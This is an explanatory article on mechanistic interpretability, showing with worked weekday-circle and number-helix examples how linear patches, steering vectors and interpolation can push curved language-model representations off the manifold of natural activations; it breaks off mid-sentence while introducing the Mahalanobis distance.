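# How linear patching of curved representations creates off-manifold activations

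## What is a linear patch, and what is a curved representation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. One of its main tools is the linear patch. A researcher runs the network on some input, stops partway, replaces or shifts some of the numbers the network has computed, and then lets it finish. Suppose the researcher thinks those numbers represent the day of the week. If swapping in the numbers for Friday makes the network answer as though the day were Friday, that is evidence that the network uses them to keep track of the day. The edit is linear because it moves the numbers along a line, a plane or some higher-dimensional flat space. But networks store some variables on circles, helices and other curves, so a linear edit can leave the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. The experiment may then fail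 even though the network uses the variable, or succeed for an unrelated reason.

### Activations, and the reason to intervene

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces a list of numbers called an activation. In the small model BERT-base, each activation has 768 numbers, so we can treat it as a vector, or a point in a space with 768 axes. A natural activation is one that the network produces on an ordinary input without outside intervention.

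The simplest way to study activations is to decode them: collect many, label each with the value of some variable, and fit a probe, a small model that predicts the value from the activation. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2, an early and small language model, arranges the weekdays in a circle, in the right order. Yet GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", about as many as random guessing would.

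Researchers intervene on a network's activations to test how it computes its output. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the logic with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose you think the network adds the first two numbers and stores the subtotal in a particular hidden unit. Given 1, 3, 5, it outputs 9, with a subtotal of 4. Given 4, 5, 6, the subtotal is 9. Suppose you then repeat the first run, but overwrite the unit with its value from the second. If you are right, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. The run you edit is the base run, and the run that supplies the new value is the source run. If such edits never change the output, the unit seems to play no part in the sum, but this inference is less reliable when representations are curved.

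### The patches

Overwriting a whole unit makes sense only if one unit stores one variable, and networks are rarely so tidy. Many units usually share in storing a variable, and each unit serves several variables. Researchers therefore patch a subspace, a line or plane or larger flat space whose directions need not line up with individual units. The basic operation is the subspace swap:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

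Here $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the chosen subspace, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term keeps the part of the base activation outside the subspace, and the second adds the part of the source activation inside it.

A patch can fail because it changes the wrong subspace, even when the network uses the variable being tested. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. The network rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden units, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), with hidden units −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input is (1, 1), with hidden units 0.60 and 1.28. If the first hidden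 unit carried the first input, copying its value from the source should change the output to "true". But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output stays "false". The network does represent the first input separately, but along a direction that combines both hidden units, so an experimenter could be misled by the failed patch. Undoing the 20-degree rotation makes the first coordinate exactly equal to the first input. Swapping in the source's value along that direction raises the result to 0.08, which changes the output to "true".

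Other linear patches need no source run. The commonest adds a steering vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Often $v$ is the difference between two group means, say the average activation over prompts whose answer is Friday minus the average over prompts whose answer is Monday. Every activation moves by the same amount, wherever it started. Interpolation is the same idea as a path. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, write it as

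$$h(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1, so that the activation travels in a straight line from $h_0$ to $h_1$. If those endpoints are the two group means, the path is just $h_0$ plus a growing multiple of the steering vector.

Replacement by the mean serves to remove a variable. The researcher puts the average over many inputs, $\bar h$, in place of the activation's own component in the subspace, so that the component no longer depends on the input:

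$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h + P\,\bar h$$

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses a hybrid method to study how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. It subtracts the mean activation for the current number of characters and adds the mean for a different number. This amounts to adding a steering vector that depends on the current number of characters.

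In all of these, the new activation differs from the old one by a vector in a linear subspace, and the formulas don't account for where natural activations lie.

### Finding the subspace and scoring the swap

One can work out the right direction by hand for the two-unit network. For real networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first writes a hypothesis as a small program, for instance "check whether the left pair match, check whether the right pair match, compare the two results". For any base and source input, the program gives the output expected if one of its variables took its value from the source. DAS rotates both activations with a matrix, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the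 outputs match the program's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher has to choose $k$ manually. A later variant, Boundless DAS, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the size of the subspace.

The score for these experiments is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. On the matching-pairs task, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the best case, while a brute-force search over groups of individual units reached 60%. With two possible answers, chance is about 50%. IIA is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy, since a network can answer every question correctly and still score badly because it solves the task in a different way. But IIA depends only on outputs, not on where the patched activation landed, so a swap that puts the network in an unusual state scores the same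 as one that doesn't, provided the output matches the prediction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect flat edits to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features (properties of the input) as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022, and a large share of them assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. The survey separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. The weak version is close to impossible to refute because it leaves open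 which features are directions, so it gives little help to someone with a steering vector, who needs to know whether a particular variable lies along a line at a particular layer of their model.

Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis differently, into the claim that every feature is one-dimensional and the claim that an activation is a sum of a few active features. They dispute only the first. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic responded in a note, edited by Adam Jermyn, in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He argued that the additive behaviour had always been the important part and that "linear" should refer to it. His definition has two conditions. When two features are present, their vectors add (composition as addition), and when a feature is present more strongly, its vector is longer but points the same way (intensity as scaling).

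Neither condition limits a feature to a single direction. In a multidimensional feature, all points on the same ray from the origin have the same meaning at different strengths, and changing the angle changes the meaning. The weekday circle seems to qualify, with Monday on one ray and Tuesday on another. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as cones, with an "intensity" direction that shows up as the radius. Olah is not at all confident the definition will last, though Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also hold that linearity need not imply one dimension.

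A weekday circle can be linear in Olah's sense and still be a poor place to use a steering vector. The straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, rather than following one ray or turning through the angles at constant strength. In practice, "linear" means different things in "linear representation hypothesis" and "linear patch", so evidence for the hypothesis on Olah's reading does not justify every linear patch.

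### Curves and the flat spaces that hold them

A manifold here is the curve or surface on which natural activations lie as one or more variables vary. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. Its linear span is the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single angle specifies a position on it, but its linear span has two dimensions because no line contains a circle.

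Engels and colleagues model the weekdays this way, sending day number $a$ to the point $(\cos(2\pi a/7), \sin(2\pi a/7))$. They found the circles by looking for clusters among the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders, which break activations into sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, larger models that get 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions right. In early layers this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, so these models use the circle. Seven days give only seven points, which might be just the corners of a heptagon rather than points on a curve. Some evidence for the curve comes from phrases such as "very late on Monday", whose points in Mistral 7B lie further round towards Tuesday.

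The gap between intrinsic dimension and span can be much wider. The number of characters since the last line break is a single quantity, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the count and got an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. The close fit doesn't show that the count lies on a line, because a linear probe also fits well when a curve advances steadily in one direction while winding in others.

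Researchers have reported several other curved representations in language models:

- Months of the year form a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the years of the twentieth century do so in GPT-2, according to Engels and colleagues.
- Whole numbers from 0 to 99 lie on a generalized helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a straight line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, as Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found.
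- Letters of the alphabet and people's ages each follow an open curve in Llama 3.1 8B, in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues.
- The chemical elements lie on a spiral in Llama 3 70B, in a result that Lee and colleagues list.

The list leans towards variables whose shape people could guess in advance. Engels and colleagues searched without such guesses, and say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable multidimensional features. There may be few such features, or the search may be missing most of them.

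### Off which manifold?

"Off-manifold" means away from the set of natural activations, but researchers define this set differently. Wurgaft and colleagues average the activations of all prompts that share an answer and fit a smooth curve through the averages. An activation is then off-manifold when it is not on the curve for that one variable. Read strictly, this definition makes nearly every natural activation slightly off-manifold, because the activations of individual prompts scatter around their average. A distance from the curve therefore means little unless compared with this scatter.

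*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses "manifold" differently in a proof about patching within a class, a group of inputs with the same label. The proof treats the class's activations as a filled disc, and a patched activation is off the manifold when it falls outside the disc. The paper also compares patched activations with the whole natural distribution, which covers every activation the network produces without intervention.

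An activation can be on the manifold in one of these senses and off it in another. A swap that turns a Monday into a Friday is supposed to move the activation out of the Monday class. The centre of the weekday circle is off the weekday curve, but if Olah's scaling condition holds, sentences with no weekday in them may produce activations there. In the circle experiment above, Engels and colleagues put the weekday coordinates exactly on the circle and set everything else to its average over all the prompts. Probably no single prompt produces that combination, so the activation is on the curve but probably outside the full natural set. The full set matters most for predicting what the network will do, because training shaped the later layers only on activations from it. It is also the hardest of the three to map, which is why so much of the evidence concerns single curves.

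## When does a linear patch leave the manifold?

Whether a patch leaves the set of natural activations depends on the shape of that set and on the kind of edit. We write $M$ for this set, using one fixed definition from those above. An edit stays in $M$ if applying it to any members of $M$ always gives a member of $M$. Each kind of linear patch requires its own condition on the shape of $M$, so one kind of patch can stay in a set that another kind leaves.

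### Swapping a subspace

Suppose every subspace swap between two members of $M$ gives another member. Pick any part inside the subspace and any part outside it that occur somewhere in $M$. Some activation $s$ has that inside part and some activation $b$ has that outside part, so swapping $s$ into $b$ joins them, and the result belongs to $M$. So $M$ must contain every combination:

$$M = \{\,p + q \;:\; p \in P(M),\; q \in (I-P)(M)\,\}$$

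Here $P(M)$ is the set of inside parts and $(I-P)(M)$ is the set of outside parts. The converse also holds, because every swap combines an inside part with an outside part. So a swap stays in $M$ for every pair exactly when $M$ contains every such combination, meaning that $M$ is a product of its inside and outside parts.

A filled rectangle with its sides along the x and y axes is the product of its x range and its y range, so copying the x coordinate of one point into another gives a point still in the rectangle. The line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) isn't such a product, and copying the x coordinate of (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives (1, 0), which is well off the segment. This happens even though the segment is straight, because x and y rise together along it and the patch changes x without changing y.

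*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), a paper on training networks whose coordinates each track a separate factor, calls this property "factorized support", where the support is the set of points with non-zero probability. Factorized support is a weaker condition than statistical independence. In a set of fruit photos, most bananas are yellow and most limes are green, so colour and kind are correlated. But if the set includes a few green bananas and yellow limes, every combination occurs and the support still factorizes. Correlation alone therefore doesn't take a swap outside $M$. However, this test counts a combination as natural even if it occurs once in a million inputs, and training will have done little to shape how the network handles such a rare combination.

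Engels and colleagues use the stricter property of independence to test whether a two-dimensional feature is really two one-dimensional features. They estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates, a measure of how dependent they are, for many rotations of the plane and keep the lowest value. This value is higher for their weekday cluster in GPT-2 than for typical clusters, so its coordinates are unusually dependent even at the best rotation. Dependence doesn't prove that a swap along one axis can leave the set, but for a circle this follows from the geometry, as the worked example below shows.

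### The proof for single coordinates

Grant and colleagues prove a related result for edits that copy individual coordinates, such as patching single hidden units. They start with a class whose activations fill a disc of radius $r$. If one activation is at the right-hand edge, at $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another is at the top edge, at $(0, r)$, then copying the first one's horizontal coordinate into the second gives $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc.

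Their general theorem covers non-empty sets in any number of dimensions and patches that copy any subset of the coordinates. Every such patch stays in the set exactly when the set is the product of its ranges along all the axes. The proof builds an arbitrary combination of values from these ranges one coordinate at a time. It starts from a natural activation with the right value on axis 1, copies in the right value on axis 2 from another natural activation, and continues to the last axis. Each step is a patch, so every activation along the way stays in the set, including the final one. If the set is also convex, each range is an unbroken interval and the set is a box with its sides along the axes, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes.

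This result guarantees that exhaustive patching will fail for some pair of activations, but it doesn't establish how many pairs fail. If the activations fill the disc evenly and the researcher draws the base and source at random, the patched activation has a $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$ chance, or about 9.5%, of landing outside the disc. If the activations lie only on the rim, almost every swap leaves the rim. So the disc proof, taken by itself, understates the problem for a thin curve.

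The theorem also assumes that the researcher copies along fixed axes and tries every subset of them, whereas DAS learns its own axes and swaps one chosen subspace. A square standing on its corner fails the theorem's test on the original axes, but a 45-degree rotation, which DAS could in principle find, turns it into an axis-aligned box that passes. The version of DAS that Grant and colleagues describe allows any invertible matrix in place of the rotation, so the axes needn't be perpendicular. For a single subspace, we need only the two-part product condition above, which is easier to meet than a product over every coordinate. A filled disc fails when you swap any one direction within its plane, however you turn the axes, but it passes when you swap the whole plane, provided that nothing outside the plane depends on the activation's position in the disc.

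### Interpolating, extrapolating and adding a vector

Interpolation between any two points of $M$ stays in $M$ exactly when $M$ is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between every pair of its points. A solid ball is convex, but a hollow shell isn't. Gaps also break convexity, even without curvature. Two separate clusters on a straight line don't form a convex set, because the segment between them crosses empty space. The average of several activations in $M$ also stays in $M$ if $M$ is convex, but may fall outside if it isn't.

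The product condition and the convexity condition are separate. Grant and colleagues built a synthetic dataset around a two-by-five grid of points. Swapping coordinates between any two grid points always gives a grid point, but interpolating between them can give a point off the grid. The dataset also has noise that is correlated between the two axes, which turns each grid point into a slanted cloud, so a swap can land near the right grid point but outside its cloud.

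Extrapolation continues past the endpoints, as when a researcher keeps raising a steering strength. It always stays in $M$ only if $M$ contains the whole infinite line through any two of its points. Such a set is flat, or affine, like a point, an infinite line, an infinite plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Language models have a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length, so they have finitely many possible inputs, and their natural activations can't fill an infinite line.

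Even at ordinary strength, adding a fixed steering vector moves at least one natural activation off the manifold $M$ if $M$ is bounded. Let $v$ be any non-zero vector, such as the difference between two distinct natural activations or group means. If adding $v$ to a natural activation always gave another natural activation, then for any natural activation $a$, the points $a + v$, $a + 2v$, and so on would all be natural. These points get arbitrarily far from $a$, so a bounded $M$ cannot contain them all.

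That argument does not depend on curvature. Suppose a network represents how positive a review is along a straight segment from 0 to 1. If we add "most positive minus most negative", which is 1, to a neutral review at 0.5, we get 1.5, which is outside the natural range. Overshoot can therefore happen in flat representations, so it is poor evidence that a variable lies on a curve. Leaving $M$ by interpolation is better evidence, because interpolating between points in a flat convex set never leaves the set.

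The table below collects the cases. "Leaves" means that at least one choice of activations takes the edit outside the set.

| Shape of $M$ | Copy x only | Copy x and y | Interpolate | Add a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment along the x axis | stays | stays | stays | leaves |
| Slanted segment | leaves | stays | stays | leaves |
| Filled disc | leaves | stays | stays | leaves |
| Circle | leaves | stays | leaves | leaves |
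| Circle whose radius depends on a third coordinate | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves |

### Weekdays on a circle

The weekday circle shows how large these effects can be. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and each later day is another 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees around. We read a patched activation as the nearest of the seven points, which is also the day with the closest angle because all seven are equally far from the centre. This rule is a reasonable stand-in for the rest of the network, because when Engels and colleagues moved Mistral 7B's activation to many positions inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mostly on the angle.

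Suppose a researcher believes that the day is encoded along one direction, and swaps only the x coordinate. Copying Monday's x into Wednesday gives (1.00, 0.97), at radius 1.40 and an angle of 44 degrees. The nearest day is Tuesday, which was in neither run. Copying Wednesday's x into Monday gives (−0.22, 0), at radius 0.22 and an angle exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday.

There are 42 ordered pairs of different days. The swap gives the source's day in 14 of them, the base's day in 10, and some third day in 14. The other four land exactly between Thursday and Friday, and in two of those the source's day is Thursday or Friday. The radii of the patched points run from 0.22 to 1.40. Only six swaps end on the circle, and they change nothing because the two days have the same x coordinate (Tuesday and Sunday, Wednesday and Saturday, Thursday and Friday).

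Choosing another axis doesn't fix the experiment. Swapping y instead of x gives the source's day in 10 pairs. No single axis can keep all the swaps on the seven points, because the points would have to form a product set. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a product set on a circle has at most two points in each row and column. It can therefore have at most four points, arranged as the corners of a rectangle, which is fewer than the seven weekdays or twelve months.

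Swapping the whole plane produces the source's day in all 42 pairs. This is almost trivial, since in this idealised picture the plane holds everything that varies, so the swap replaces one natural activation with another. But the circle is as curved as before, so curvature alone does not break a swap that covers the full linear span. The one-dimensional swap failed because its subspace was smaller than the span, and increasing its size from one to two dimensions would raise the score from 14 to 42. For the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose span needs about six dimensions, swapping one or two would presumably cause the same trouble.

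A steering vector does worse. "Thursday minus Monday" is (−1.90, 0.43), and a researcher might add it to a day hoping to shift it three days later. The table below shows the result for each day.

| Starting day | Position (x, y) | Radius afterwards | Nearest day | Three days later would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | Thursday | Thursday |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
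| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 2.55 | Thursday | Saturday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 2.93 | Thursday | Sunday |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 2.80 | Thursday or Friday | Monday |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 2.19 | Friday | Tuesday |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 1.32 | Friday | Wednesday |

The vector gives the intended answer only for Monday, the starting day used to define it, because moving three days forward requires a different displacement from each day. If we instead read the vector as "make it Thursday", it works for four of the seven days, but it puts the activation far outside the circle for three of those four.

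Interpolating from Monday to Thursday instead moves the activation inside the circle. The midpoint has radius 0.22 and an angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. It is 0.81 from those two days and 1.22 from the farthest day, so it hardly favours any of them. Replacing the activation with the mean of all seven days puts it at the exact centre, equally far from every day.

How far a linear patch lands from the manifold depends on how far it moves the activation. On a circle of radius $R$, the midpoint of a straight segment of length $c$ lies about $c^2/8R$ inside the circle, if $c$ is small compared with $R$. A step of length $s$ along the tangent ends about $s^2/2R$ outside. Curvature is $1/R$, so both errors grow in proportion to the curvature and to the square of the distance moved. When the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between neighbouring days is $0.10R$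 inside it, compared with $0.78R$ for Monday and Thursday, so a short step may work where a long one fails.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) tested linear steering on two classes of points, placed as separate patches on a synthetic surface of adjustable curvature. Beyond a curvature of about 8, linear steering degraded severely because it pushed the points off the surface. At any given curvature, the gap between linear steering and a curved alternative widened as the steering strength rose. The value of 8 is specific to this synthetic set-up, so it can't serve as a threshold for real networks.

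The space inside a curve isn't always empty, either. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the curve consists of activations for which a language model's predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and a varying mean. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 brought the predicted mean to 500, but the variance was much larger than for natural activations on the curve. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. The straight line therefore seems to have changed the standard deviation as well as the mean.

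### A circle that changes with context

Swapping the full span worked for the weekdays because nothing outside the plane depended on what was inside it. Now let the circle's radius depend on context, say on how firmly a sentence commits to a day, and let the network store that firmness in a third coordinate $z$:

$$h = (z\cos\theta,\; z\sin\theta,\; z)$$

The angle $\theta$ gives the day. Activations for firm sentences lie on a circle of radius 1 at $z = 1$, and those for hedged sentences lie on a circle of radius 0.75 at $z = 0.75$. Both circles lie on a cone. Suppose we use a hedged Friday as the source and a firm Monday as the base, and swap the whole weekday plane. The patched activation has Friday's angle, a radius of 0.75 and $z = 1$. Every natural activation at $z = 1$ has a radius of 1, so the patched activation is off the cone even though we swapped the circle's entire span.

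The patched activation is still closest in angle to Friday, but whether the network reads it as Friday depends on the later layers. Suppose they contain one detector unit for each day, which measures how far the activation extends towards that day, subtracts $0.8z$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. These units identify the day correctly on natural activations. The Friday unit outputs 0.20 for a firm Friday and 0.15 for a hedged one, and the other six output zero. After the swap, the Friday unit computes 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05 and outputs zero, as do the other six. The patch only erases the answer, even though the network reads the day from the plane we swapped.

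When the same swap is run in the other direction, with a firm Friday as the source and a hedged Monday as the base, the Friday unit outputs 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, more than any natural activation produces. The Thursday and Saturday units also switch on, at 0.02, though they stay at zero on a natural Friday. The geometry is identical in both directions, but the swap fails in one and overshoots in the other, so a score averaged over both would hide the difference.

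Swapping all three coordinates would keep the activation on the cone, but it would also copy the source's context, so the experiment would no longer test the day alone. A better edit rotates the base activation's position in the plane from Monday's angle to Friday's. This preserves the radius, which still fits the context, so the activation stays on the cone. But the rotation depends on which two days are involved, so it isn't a swap or a steering vector.

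Networks do seem to build circles like this one. The cones that Engels and colleagues described are one sign, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives more direct evidence from weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper varies how strongly sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favour one day. When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence clearly indicated one. The angle stayed close to one of the two candidate days rather than falling between them.

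Context also shifts the whole circle within the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues took about 50,000 snippets of web text that end in a weekday and projected the activations at that last word into the plane. The activations for a single day scattered by 0.65 radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the last word of each snippet with each of the other six days and subtracted the snippet's average over the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, so most of it came from the preceding text shifting all seven days together.

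This is a problem for a plane swap, because the swap copies the source's shift into the base's context. If the shifts in two unrelated snippets are independent, these figures imply a typical mismatch of roughly 0.86 of the radius, nearly the distance between adjacent days. Later layers may correct for the shift using information outside the plane, but then they would apply the base's correction to the source's shift. The successful circle interventions of Engels and colleagues are consistent with this. They used one sentence template, so the context hardly varied, and they did not copy coordinates from a source.

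Other edits handle some kinds of context and fail on others. Swapping one mean for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts, keeps the base's sideways shift but doesn't adjust for scale. Applied to the hedged Monday above, with means taken from firm sentences, it ends up 0.49 away from the natural hedged Friday. Rotating about a fixed centre adjusts for scale but fails when the circle has shifted.

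Numbers are another case in which a circle depends on something outside its own plane. On the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, if the base is 23 and the source is 47, swapping only the period-10 circle, which encodes the last digit, makes that circle correspond to 7. The position along the helix's line still corresponds to 23, and the period-5 circle still corresponds to a number ending in 3 or 8. No whole number has that combination. The helix contains a circle and a line but isn't their product, because the same number determines the position on both.

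Some networks have no plane that a patch could swap. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studies small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, trained to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest, with 48 or 64 hidden units, distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of a vector rather than its direction. These representations form nested layers, like an onion, and any direction cuts through several layers, so swapping a subspace would disturb several positions at once. Networks with 128 or more hidden units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, so the layers may arise because the smaller networks lack room, though the paper also gives evidence that the larger networks are compatible with onion-like mechanisms.

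### Do the weekdays fill the circle?

So far $M$ has been the whole circle, or the cone built from it. Gupta and colleagues find that the average activations of real neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart instead of an even 51.4, but this is a small correction. It matters much more whether any natural activations lie between the days. If none do, then $M$ is seven clusters, and the researcher has added the curve through them.

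Gupta and colleagues reproduce the shift towards Tuesday in phrases like "very late on Monday", but doubt that it encodes the time. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. To test whether the model uses the shift, they gave it prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day, changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the weekday plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

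Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either, because it mostly moves activations inwards. In natural text, the activations form seven separate clusters once the researchers remove the shift due to context.

If $M$ is those seven clusters, the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is off the manifold whether we reach it by a straight line or a curved path. The straight-line midpoint is only 0.10 inside the circle, but it is about 0.45 from either cluster's centre, roughly twice the scatter within a cluster. The curved path that Wurgaft and colleagues recommend avoids the empty interior of the circle but still crosses the empty gaps between the days. Weekdays may be an unusually hard case for continuity because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work.

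## How often does this happen in real networks, and how is it measured?

The geometry of curved representations means that a linear patch can produce activations outside the natural set. Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with three common patching methods, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. Their experiments don't measure how often it happens, because they compare whole sets of activations and don't count how many patched ones fall outside the natural set.

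### Three methods on Llama models

Mean-difference patching, the simplest of the three, adds the difference between two group means. Grant and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on how a language model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, for example that Alice lives in one city and Bob in another. They patched Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts, at four token positions and at every layer.

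The sparse autoencoder test replaced activations at layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions and compared 2,000 of these with 2,000 natural activations. The replacement was not meant to change a variable, so any divergence is reconstruction error. The third test used Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a price fell within a stated range. This test compared 1,000 patched activations with 1,000 natural ones.

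A patched set can differ from a natural sample just because it has a different mix of values, for instance more Fridays. To account for this, Grant and colleagues paired each patched activation with the natural activation it was meant to imitate. They measured how far the patched activations and their natural counterparts each were from the same natural sample, using the counterparts' distance as the baseline. The patched set exceeded this baseline for all three methods. Grant and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong. Some divergence is harmless for a given claim, and a later section covers the kind that isn't.

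They also plotted the natural and patched activations along the two directions in which the combined data varied most. For mean-difference patching they chose layer 10, where the measured divergence was smallest, but they note that this measure did not always match how divergent the plots looked. A displacement can easily be invisible in a plot that shows only two of 4,096 dimensions.

In a separate synthetic experiment, Grant and colleagues trained 30 alignments (the learned transformations that DAS uses) on some classes and tested them on others. Each extra 0.01 of divergence during training was associated with an IIA about 0.003 lower on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA. But the 30 runs mix three training objectives, two of which directly reduce divergence, so the correlation may partly reflect the choice of objective.

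### What the measures give at the centre of the weekday circle

The centre of the weekday circle is a good test of these measures, because replacing the weekday component with its mean moves every activation there. In the idealised case, the circle has radius 1 and 100 natural activations lie at the exact position of each day.

Grant and colleagues' main measure is the earth mover's distance. It pairs up the two sets so as to keep the total movement as small as possible, then gives the average distance moved:

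$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-\hat h_j\rVert$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves between natural activation $h_i$ and patched activation $\hat h_j$. If all 700 patched activations are at the centre, each moves one radius, so the distance is 1. (The software setting that Grant and colleagues report, $p=2$, normally uses half the squared distance, which would give 0.5.) If only seven are at the centre and the rest match natural activations, the distance is 0.01, so a few bad patches barely raise it.

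Variation in other directions also hides the problem. Suppose the activations have 100 further coordinates that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.23. Two natural activations for the same day are then typically about 3.25 apart, and moving one of them to the centre of the circle raises that distance only to 3.40.

The other measures score one patched activation at a time. The local PCA (principal component analysis) distance is the patched activation's distance from the closest of a set of flat pieces, each of which approximates the manifold near one natural activation. PCA finds the directions in which that activation's nearest neighbours vary, and the piece spans enough of them to cover 95% of the variance.

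If natural activations fill the circle evenly and each set of neighbours covers less than about 100 degrees, each flat piece is a tangent line. The centre scores 1 because it is one radius from every tangent. Every point outside the circle lies on some tangent line, so it scores about 0 however far out it is, and all the overshoots in the steering table above would go undetected. If the natural activations form seven round clusters instead, the neighbours vary in both directions, so the flat piece is the whole plane and even the centre scores 0.

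The local linear reconstruction error is the distance between a patched activation and its reconstruction as a weighted sum of its nearest natural neighbours. Grant and colleagues call this sum a convex combination, which would require non-negative weights, but their formula only requires the weights to add up to one. Weights of 1.33 on Monday, −1.66 on Tuesday and 1.33 on Wednesday therefore give the exact centre of the weekday circle. Any point in the plane can be written this way using any three points that aren't on one line, so the score is 0 everywhere in the plane, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large weights.

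Kernel density estimation puts a Gaussian bump on each natural activation and adds up the bumps' heights at the patched activation. Grant and colleagues use the negative logarithm of this sum, so a higher score means a less typical activation. The result depends on the width of the bumps, which they set by cross-validation or by Silverman's rule, a standard formula based on the spread of the data, the sample size and the number of dimensions. For our 700 points in a plane, the rule gives a width of 0.24, and the estimated density at the centre is about a thousandth of that at any day. In 4,096 dimensions, the rule gives about 0.70 for the same spread, because extra samples barely narrow the bumps. At that width, and ignoring the other dimensions, the bumps overlap in the middle, and the estimated density is about 20% higher at the centre than at any day.

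### The convex hull and the single Gaussian

Two other tests do not flag the centre as unusual. A hull test checks whether a point lies in the convex hull of the natural activations, the smallest convex region that contains them. The centre passes because it is the average of the seven days. The test can never flag an interpolation between natural activations, or replacement by their mean, because the hull contains all such points by definition. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a patched activation onto the hull of its intended class. That makes sense for a compact cluster such as the Fridays, but if a class wraps around a curve, the projection does not move points in the empty middle.

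The Mahalanobis distance, which is not among Grant and colleagues' measures, fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the natural activations and measures how far an activation $a$ is from the mean, relative to the spread in each direction:

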